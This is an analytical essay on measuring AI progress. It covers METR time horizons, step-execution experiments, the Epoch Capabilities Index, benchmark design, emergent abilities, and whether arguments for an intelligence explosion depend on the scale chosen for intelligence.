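Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from knowledge and planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The instructions contained the whole plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

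The first experiment used one word per turn and tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the improvement showed no sign of diminishing. Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes from each family and did not try to fit a scaling law.

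A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have lasted 69 turns. These models did worse because their accuracy fell as they went on, which breaks the formula's first assumption. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, as one would expect if models are less accurate on long inputs. It fell further as the share of errors in those answers rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

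Larger models mostly kept their accuracy over many turns when their earlier answers were correct. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Reasoning before each answer fixed this. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate on turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at a task rather than continue a text in the most likely way. The models' earlier reasoning was also removed from the conversation, which may have made each turn more independent.

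The paper's headline step counts come from a different test, in which models had to add up many numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without writing out their reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not get past six steps.

If the formula held here, GPT-5's result would imply a step accuracy of 99.99% and Gemini's 99.81%, so a gap of less than a fifth of a percentage point would produce an 18-fold difference in length. But a sum can be split into parts, and an ordinary program could compute it without errors, so a model that adds up 2,176 numbers can't necessarily complete a project with 2,176 steps. Real agents can also notice and undo mistakes, which the formula rules out.

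### METR's time horizons

METR measures task length in human working time instead of steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. AI agents then attempt each task several times. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the chance of success that is equivalent to

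odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at once. METR wants long tasks to be coherent pieces of work, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals the next problem.

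In March 2025 the longest horizon was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. The doubling time has also shortened, from about seven months in METR's original study to 131 days for models released since 2023, measured on the tasks METR (2026) updated in January. The November figure is about 3.6 months, so horizons grow tenfold in a year. The trend has therefore become steeper even on a logarithmic axis.

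The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis handled uncertain human times and failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon also fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. On a different set of machine-learning tasks, *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for the same model and a doubling time of 4.8 months. It uses a language model's predictions of how long people would take.

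If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, every horizon would be wrong by that factor too. This would not affect the doubling time or the exponent of a power law between horizon and compute, but both would change if the error grew with task length.

### Why measure difficulty in human time?

In the AXRP interview, METR's David Rein says that researchers usually call one AI system smarter than another if it solves problems that fewer people can solve. This misses something important, because models that do well in mathematical olympiads have failed at booking flights. METR therefore tries to factor out expertise by timing people who already have it. Rein thinks the number of actions a task requires would also be a reasonable measure, but harder to estimate.

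Timing only the experts leaves out how many people can do a task at all. The interviewer gives the example of multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation. Both may take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. The two tasks would still be equally hard on METR's axis.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the performance of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to check how human time relates to difficulty for AI. They used item response theory and let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line against the logarithm of human time. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both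 are tenfold increases.

They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into time. After a linear rescaling, these estimates almost matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons. The same results therefore show roughly steady progress over much of the period when plotted as ability, and exponential progress when plotted as hours. The AI data give no reason to prefer hours, but the fact that employers pay for people's time does.

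### Explanations based on failure rates

A possible explanation for the regular doubling of horizons comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), which suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. The agent's 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If the failure rate halves every seven months, horizons at every level of reliability double in the same time.

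This is essentially Sinha and colleagues' formula with minutes in place of steps. Human time matters in this explanation only because longer tasks contain more chances to fail, so the trend could reflect a steady fall in errors.

Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis of a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes later analyses that fitted a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^κ)

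where S is the chance of success and c sets the scale. A shape κ of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower κ gives one that declines as the task goes on. The best models came out between 0.6 and 0.9, and people at about 0.37. *Within-task hazards* warns, however, that these curves can't separate a failure rate that declines during a task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In a mixture, the hard tasks drag down success at every length, while the easy ones keep it from collapsing on long tasks.

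Repeated runs suggest that differences between tasks are a large part of the explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the systems that Nguyen and Fithian studied, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the attempts had been independent and the chance of success had depended only on the system and how long the task takes people.

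The shape of the curve matters a lot to anyone who needs reliable work. If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 23 minutes with a constant failure rate, but about 84 seconds with a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

### From longer tasks to compute and money

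We can roughly estimate k by using the time horizon as a proxy for value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons, with a range of 31% to 71%, and compute for the rest. Since 2023, horizons have grown about sevenfold a year on METR's January figures. If 54% of that growth, measured in logarithms, came from compute, and training compute grew fourfold a year, horizons rose as compute to the power 0.75, with a range of 0.4 to 0.96. Because the whole range is below 1, returns to compute diminished, though less steeply than by most technical measures.

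At November's doubling time, the same calculation gives an exponent of 0.9, with a range of 0.5 to 1.15. This assumes that the algorithms' share and the growth of compute haven't changed. The estimate is far above the 0.15 that follows from the Chinchilla law and a constant error rate per step, perhaps because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning reduce errors in ways that pretraining loss doesn't capture.

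The claim that value is proportional to the horizon is much less certain. Sinha and colleagues defend it by noting that employers often pay people for their time. But an employer who can divide a project into one-hour pieces gains little from an agent that can complete eight-hour tasks. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of an employee who knows the project.

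Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such horizons with data on how AI performs research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would matter little for k, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. The extrapolations convert scores on Epoch AI's capability index into horizons, which may account for some of the gap. The comparison still suggests that the choice of tasks affects how fast the horizon grows as well as how long it is.

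Another objection concerns running costs. Ord has argued that each hour of work may become more expensive as horizons lengthen. If running costs stay at a fixed share of what a person would charge, subtracting them reduces value by a constant factor and leaves k unchanged. If the share rises, k is lower for net value than for gross value.

### Returns to ability among people

Data on human workers can help test the claim that equal steps of intelligence bring growing value. Coward and Sackett (1990), in *Linearity of Ability–Performance Relationships*, examined 174 studies, averaging about 210 workers each, that compared scores on a US government aptitude test with job performance. The relationship departed from a straight line about as often as would be expected by chance. This is evidence against a plateau in performance, but it doesn't support exponential growth either.

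Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked at a wider range of outcomes in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, using four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Higher ability was almost never harmful, and they found no threshold above which it stopped helping. This result alone doesn't show whether returns diminish, because outcomes can keep improving even if each increase in ability helps less than the last.

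Both kinds of evidence depend on the units. IQ scores come from ranks, and supervisors' ratings of workers have no natural unit. Income has one, but researchers often analyse its logarithm. If each standard deviation of ability raises pay by 15% and someone of average ability earns €40,000, people one, two and three standard deviations higher earn €46,000, €52,900 and about €60,800. The gains grow in euros but are equal in log wages. If each standard deviation added €6,000 instead, returns would be steady in euros and diminishing in log wages.

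*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a military entrance test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them in income.

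A chart in euros exaggerates this kind of flattening. If ability rose steadily with log wages, going from €30,000 to €60,000 would bring the same gain in ability as going from €60,000 to €120,000, so the curve would flatten on a euro axis. Rescaling the wage axis can't remove the dip at the very top as long as wages stay in order. But the dip doesn't show that extra ability stops raising pay, because the chart plots the average ability of people at each wage, not the average wage of people at each level of ability. Luck or family background may decide who reaches the highest incomes.

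The human figures make the size of Altman's claim easier to judge. Tests of language models suggest a gain of about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute. If value rose by 15% with each standard deviation, as in the invented example, k would be only 0.06. If value doubled, k would still be only 0.3, and it would reach 1 only if value rose tenfold with each standard deviation. None of these three studies suggests that pay rises that steeply with ability. But a wage is the price of one person's time, whereas improving a model improves every copy of it. A small gain that makes a model reliable enough to take over a whole type of work could raise the model's value far more than the same gain would raise an employee's salary.

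## The view that capability scores have no meaningful intervals

Anyone who says that value doubles with each standard deviation of ability assumes that every standard deviation is the same amount of ability. The claim that each tenfold increase in compute adds an equal amount of intelligence needs a similar assumption. Lewis (2026) rejects that assumption in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that we can usually use AI scores to tell which of two systems is more capable, but not how much more, so nobody can say whether capability is growing steadily, speeding up or levelling off.

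Suppose a system's score is an increasing function f of its compute, and we trust only the ranking of the systems. We can then rescale the scores with any increasing function h. If h is the inverse of f, the rescaled scores plotted against compute form a straight line, and other choices of h produce any other increasing curve. The same ranking is therefore compatible with diminishing, steady and accelerating returns.

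Comparing two series of scores leaves less freedom to choose a scale, because the same rescaling h must apply to both. If one company took two years to get from the level of system A to that of system B, and another took one year, relabelling the scores doesn't change those times.

Lewis also accepts that people can sometimes rank the gaps between systems as well as the systems themselves. For example, the difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly bigger than the one between Iceland and the United States. So some relabellings of AI scores are absurd, such as raising them all to the 250th power. But many that aren't absurd would still turn steady progress into accelerating progress.

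### Lewis's verdict on each measure

Lewis distinguishes two links, one from a measurement to the thing it measures and one from that thing to what we care about. In sprinting, both links are close, so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, we can measure running speed just as exactly, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better. A weak link is often good enough for ranking people, but comparing the sizes of the gaps between them requires both links to be almost exact.

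Elo ratings pass the first test, since a rating gap gives the odds of winning. Lewis objects that most work isn't a contest. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will prefer Alice almost every time, while one who notices only differences of 50% or more will choose between them nearly at random. Alice's rating lead would therefore be large with the first employer and tiny with the second, even though her productivity is the same.

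Lewis compares test loss to human reaction time. Reaction time has a true zero and a natural unit, and correlates weakly with intelligence, but nobody thinks reacting twice as fast means being twice as intelligent.

Time horizons have a natural unit too. Lewis plotted METR's horizons against the share of METR's tasks that each model completes, and found that every 6 percentage points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Pass rates, much like Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, therefore rise steadily while hours rise exponentially. Lewis suspects that the exponential comes from people, whose time on a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder relative to their ability. On this view, a log scale of hours would be closer to a scale of ability.

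Lewis also argues that measuring capability in minutes leads to an absurd result. The time horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the ten weeks between the two releases would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because euros are still a suitable unit for revenue when a company's revenue more than doubles in a year, even though the increase is larger than its revenue in any earlier year. The example does show that few people have hours in mind when they talk about how capable a model is.

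Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure. The amount a customer will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to that customer, but not how much more capable the model is.

### How a benchmark bends the curve

A benchmark's ceiling may be below 100% if some official answers are wrong, and its floor may be above zero because guessing earns 25% on four-option questions. Gains shrink near either end regardless of how the models themselves are changing.

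Between the lowest and highest possible scores, the shape of the curve depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose the first of three successive models can answer only easy questions, the second can also answer medium ones, and the third can answer everything. On a test with 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard questions, they score 60, 90 and 100, which looks like diminishing returns. On a test with 10 easy, 30 medium and 60 hard questions, they score 10, 40 and 100, which looks like acceleration. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the choice test designers face between questions of similar difficulty, which make a test very sensitive over a narrow range, and questions of widely varying difficulty, which cover a wider range but leave few questions at each level.

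Lizka gives a real example, FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. That could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics, or one new skill that works on 60 similar problems. Only someone who looks at the problems can tell which. Even the ranking of models can be doubtful, because some solve more of the hardest problems but fewer of the others.

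Replacing old benchmarks adds another distortion. Benchmarks tend to reach their ceilings within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and researchers then write harder ones. They have the strongest reason to do so where the old tests can't distinguish current models, so questions may cluster around the abilities of the models people most want to compare. A small improvement in those abilities would then raise the score a lot. Averaging many benchmarks won't necessarily help, since their designers face the same pressures. Lizka suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth only about three independent observations.

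### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get past individual ceilings. Its method, which Epoch AI developed with researchers at Google DeepMind, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer adjusts all the values of C, D and α together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Models tested on several benchmarks connect the easy tests to the hard ones.

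The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius. Epoch AI now fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

The intervals come from the assumed curve. Solving the equation for capability gives

C − D = (1/α) · ln(score / (1 − score))

so equal steps of capability are equal steps in the log-odds of a correct answer. Epoch AI also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. With α set to 1 in both cases, the two curves convert the same scores into different gaps.

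| Rise in benchmark score | Rise in capability with the S-curve | Rise in capability with the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 90% to 99% | 2.40 | 0.09 |

Going from 80% to 90% is twice as big a step as going from 50% to 60% on the S-curve, but the same size on the straight line. Both fit the data almost equally well, with the S-curve explaining 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%.

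Lewis regards this choice as fairly harmless for long trends. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so most reasonable curves would give similar results. Lewis thinks the more serious assumption is that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. The method relies on this assumption to separate improvement in the models from changes in the tests. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

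Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. In an early version, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, yet many users had found the later jump less impressive. Epoch AI suggested that many intermediate releases may have dulled the effect of GPT-5, or that the data on older models may have been too sparse. Lewis offers a simpler explanation, that the intervals never measured impressiveness.

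The index also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Anthropic's models do better than their index values predict on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Adding more coding tests would therefore raise them relative to their rivals, so sceptics who accept the index as a ranking may be conceding slightly too much.

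### Testing for acceleration

In its first search for a change of speed, Epoch AI found one in spring 2024, when annual progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 of the index's original units. That increase, a factor of 1.95, fell just short of the doubling that counted as an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more careful test on four metrics: its own index, METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well they predicted the following six months. It then added the next observation and repeated this. It also prepared the data in four ways to check that the frequency of releases wasn't driving the result.

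Three of the four metrics showed clear acceleration. A pair of straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test couldn't establish an exact growth rate. The fourth metric, WeirdML V2, didn't show clear acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The other three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

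Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizons before testing them, because this made the trend roughly straight. "Acceleration" in that series therefore means the doubling time shortened. If Epoch AI had used untransformed hours, even a constant doubling time would have counted as acceleration.

A sceptic can also make the change of slope in the index disappear. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year and the best reasoning models 14. The two groups hardly overlap, with scores of about 126 to 138 for the first and about 137 to 162 for the second. If we stretch the scale below 137 by a factor of 14/6, all the models stay in order and both groups gain about 14 points a year. But the jump between the two trend lines in September 2024 remains, and grows from 4.7 points to about 11. Relabelling can thus turn an increase in the rate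 of progress into a single jump with the same rate before and after, but it can't remove the break altogether.

Lewis notes that benchmark designers turned to mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at about the time reasoning models appeared. Benchmarks released since 2024 have curves about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the newer tests favour what reasoning models do best, the index would exaggerate their progress. Lewis sees a similar break in METR's tasks, where the shortest quarter come mainly from a different collection from the rest. The two accelerations might then both result from the choice of tests, in which case they wouldn't be independent evidence.

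Steeper curves could mean that researchers have written better tests. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and Epoch AI's data fit a real acceleration equally well. Recalculating the index with only old benchmarks would help in principle, but Lewis expects the remaining data to be too sparse to show much.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

Researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In their charts, performance stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. They measured size mainly by training compute, as Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* explains. They catalogued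 137 such abilities, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed many of the jumps to the vertical axis, because many tests gave credit only for an exactly correct answer. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are Mirage* gives the example of addition, where an answer with one wrong digit gets the same score on such a test as an answer that is off by a billion.

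Counting only fully correct answers can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose an answer has five digits, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵. As p rises in equal steps through 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, that chance goes from 0.03% to 1%, 8%, 33% and 100%. A pass mark makes the effect more extreme. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's size, but the published result changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the score passes the mark.

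Schaeffer and colleagues found that smoother scoring turned such jumps into gradual, predictable curves. They also used the harsher kind of score to produce apparent emergence in a vision model, where nobody had reported any. This is strong evidence that the scoring rule can create a jump. But calling the jump a mirage also assumes that the digit-by-digit score is the real one. Someone who needs a correct total gains almost nothing as p rises from 20% to 40%, and a great deal as it rises from 80% to 100%.

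Later results suggest that scoring isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, used two multiple-choice exams to test models at intermediate stages of training. It scored them by accuracy and by two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the right option. All three measures began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

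If performance doesn't improve at all until a certain point, no order-preserving rescaling can create improvement before it, though rescaling can change how sharp the later rise looks. It is hard to show that performance was truly flat, because noise might have hidden a small improvement. Berti and colleagues add that some discontinuities survive as a split between training runs: models that differ only in their random starting values can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. They think the best evidence for emergence would be an internal mechanism that explains the ability, which researchers have yet to look for in most of the 137 cases.

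### Two opposite complaints about one axis

The economist Gary Smith blamed the horizontal axis instead. In Mind Matters' *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2* (2023), Smith argued that plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters can make ordinary progress look like an explosion. Smith had first used a straight line as an example, until readers pointed out that it would eventually pass 100%. The second example was a curve with diminishing returns. A simple formula with the same behaviour is

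accuracy = 100% × X / (X + 100)

where X is the number of parameters in billions.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Percentage points gained per extra billion | Percentage points gained from the tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.90 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.45 | 40.9 |

Each extra billion parameters adds less than the one before, so a chart with parameters on an ordinary axis flattens from the start. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is almost flat up to 1 billion and then rises steeply. Smith considers both charts sensible, because the first shows the effect of adding a fixed number of parameters and the second shows the effect of a percentage increase. But the steep rise in the second chart does not show that something sudden happened inside the models.

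Ord's complaint about logarithmic axes sounds like the opposite, that they make weak gains look respectable. Both complaints follow from the same formula. If u is the natural logarithm of X, the slope on the logarithmic chart is

dy/du = X · dy/dX

The gain from each extra unit is multiplied by X, which grows along the axis. If that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/X, the two effects cancel and the chart is a straight line, so steeply diminishing returns look steady, as in Ord's case. If the gain shrinks more slowly, the line bends upwards and mildly diminishing returns look explosive, as in Smith's case.

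The same chart could lead a reader to underestimate the cost of progress, as Ord worries, and to overestimate how suddenly it happens, as Smith worries.

But Smith goes too far in saying that simple extrapolation would predict the later gains perfectly, which is true only for someone who knew the formula. On a test of 200 questions, the two smallest models in the table would get about 0.2 and 2 answers right on average. A researcher who saw only those results would have very little to extrapolate from, and could reasonably be surprised by the largest model's success. Rescaling the horizontal axis also can't explain a truly flat stretch, since it doesn't change the scores.

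### A precedent from schools

In 2013 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that the choice of intervals can change how the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children appears to develop from the start of school to third grade. They rescaled scores from two large surveys while keeping every child in the same order. Plausible rescalings reversed the gap's growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other.

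For example, suppose one group's average score rises from 20 to 50 and another's from 30 to 62. The gap grows from 10 points to 12, but if we take natural logarithms of the averages, it shrinks from 0.41 to 0.22. The second group is ahead throughout on both scales, but whether its lead grows or shrinks depends on which scale we use.

The same problem applies to claims that one AI company is pulling away from another on a capability index. Measuring the lead in months avoids it, because that requires only the date when each company reached a given level.

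### Can the intervals be rescued?

One reply is that item response theory can justify equal intervals. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Researchers can test this pattern against data, and most ways of rescaling ability would break it. So when the model fits, the intervals are more than a convention.

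Epoch AI's benchmarks don't meet this condition because they differ in steepness, so one unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by a different factor on each. But even a perfect fit would allow more than one scale. The Rasch model has the same form as the Elo formula, so researchers can report ability as C or, like playing strength in chess, as e^C. If C rises steadily, e^C grows exponentially, yet both give the same chance of success on every question. A commenter on Lewis's essay makes this point about Elo and Epoch AI's index. Item response theory can therefore narrow an endless choice of scales to a few, but those few include one on which progress is steady and one on which it is exponential.

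Another reply is that AI researchers should perhaps prefer the scale that gives the simplest laws, the one on which the most relationships are straight lines. Physicists faced a similar choice of scale with early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so the two kinds of thermometer gave slightly different temperatures between the fixed points. Physicists eventually found a scale that was supported by theory and didn't depend only on how a particular liquid expands.

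Some evidence suggests that the intervals on Epoch AI's index are meaningful. The index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, and it accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. A scale chosen at random would be unlikely to do both. However, each Llama family has only four models, and the slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20. Taking the exponential of the index would also turn the same straight lines into power laws, which are hardly more complicated. If researchers choose a scale because it makes past progress follow a straight line, the straight line isn't itself a discovery, though they can still learn something when a later result departs from it.

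Even for temperature, the choice of scale isn't fully settled. Another commenter on Lewis's essay points out that someone working near absolute zero might reasonably treat the step from 10 to 100 kelvin as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. The laws of heat and work give physicists good reasons to use the kelvin scale, but AI researchers have no comparable theory that connects capability to anything else.

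The most practical reply is to tie scores to outcomes. Bond and Lang did this in later work, replacing each test score with the average years of education that children with that score eventually completed. Because a year of education is a natural unit, they could measure on this scale whether the gap between Black and white children was growing. After correcting for measurement error, they found that the gap was large but roughly constant across the early school years.

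Epoch AI estimated that 5 points on its index corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's January estimate of 131 days. Someone who cares about the length of tasks can therefore convert a steady rise in the index into an exponential rise in hours without knowing which represents "true" capability.

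The curve's shape also depends on the outcome chosen. Lewis notes that, as horizons grew from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on programmers' productivity in METR's studies went from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%, though the later figure comes with many caveats. No simple conversion from hours would have predicted a change of sign, so researchers have to choose the outcome first. Lewis recommends asking narrower questions, such as whether AI is making cyberattacks worse, and answering them with counts of incidents or the price of insurance. But these figures are available only after people have used a model for some time, and a conversion that held for earlier models may fail for the next one.

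## Whether an intelligence explosion depends on the unit of intelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Defenders of the idea usually expect intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But if capability scores only rank systems, as Lewis argues, neither "accelerating" nor "orders of magnitude" has a clear meaning.

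### Chalmers's generations and Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's remark into a step-by-step argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He supposes that people build a machine more intelligent than themselves by some amount δ. If each machine can then build another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the series eventually reaches superintelligence, which he defines as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends on his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

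The comparison with a mouse requires an interval scale because it involves two gaps in intelligence, while the proportionality thesis requires a ratio scale. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point.

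A logarithmic scale turns the steady 10% gains into equal steps of 0.095. If the first system scores 1 on that scale, its successors improve by 9.5%, 8.7% and 8.0%, so the same machines show diminishing returns. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of it, perhaps its logarithm. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence. This doesn't help much when people have different intuitions about the size of a gap.

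Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not use the concept of intelligence. It requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that improves the ability to create systems with more G. It also requires a capacity H that we care about, such as scientific reasoning. The link between G and H needs no units, since a large enough increase in G only has to produce some increase in H. But G must grow by at least a constant ratio in each generation. Without some such condition, every machine could have more G than its creator while G never passed some limit.

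Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses an equation instead, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, describes as true by definition:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much optimization power it takes to add one unit of intelligence. Any forecast comes from assumptions about how these two quantities change, and both assumptions depend on the unit. A commenter in the reading group asked whether doubling a computer's power makes it twice as smart, because it can calculate twice as many square roots, or smarter by a constant amount, because it can forecast the weather a fixed number of days further ahead.

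Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law and software advances. Recalcitrance must then fall in inverse proportion to intelligence. If the system's own contribution to research also grows in proportion to its intelligence, and equals that of outside researchers at the start, the equation becomes

dI/dt = c · I · (1 + I)

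where I is 1 at the start and c is the growth rate that outside researchers would achieve alone. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and goes to infinity at month 18.

### Thorstad's demand for a measure

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. He distinguishes relative growth, in which going from 1 to 2 units counts the same as going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, in which it counts the same as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. It may also be too slow to count as an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20. This is why most models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth, which goes to infinity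 at a finite date.

Some of Thorstad's objections hardly depend on how anyone measures intelligence. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the program can run at most ten times faster. The size of atoms also limits how small chip makers can make transistors, whatever scale we use for intelligence.

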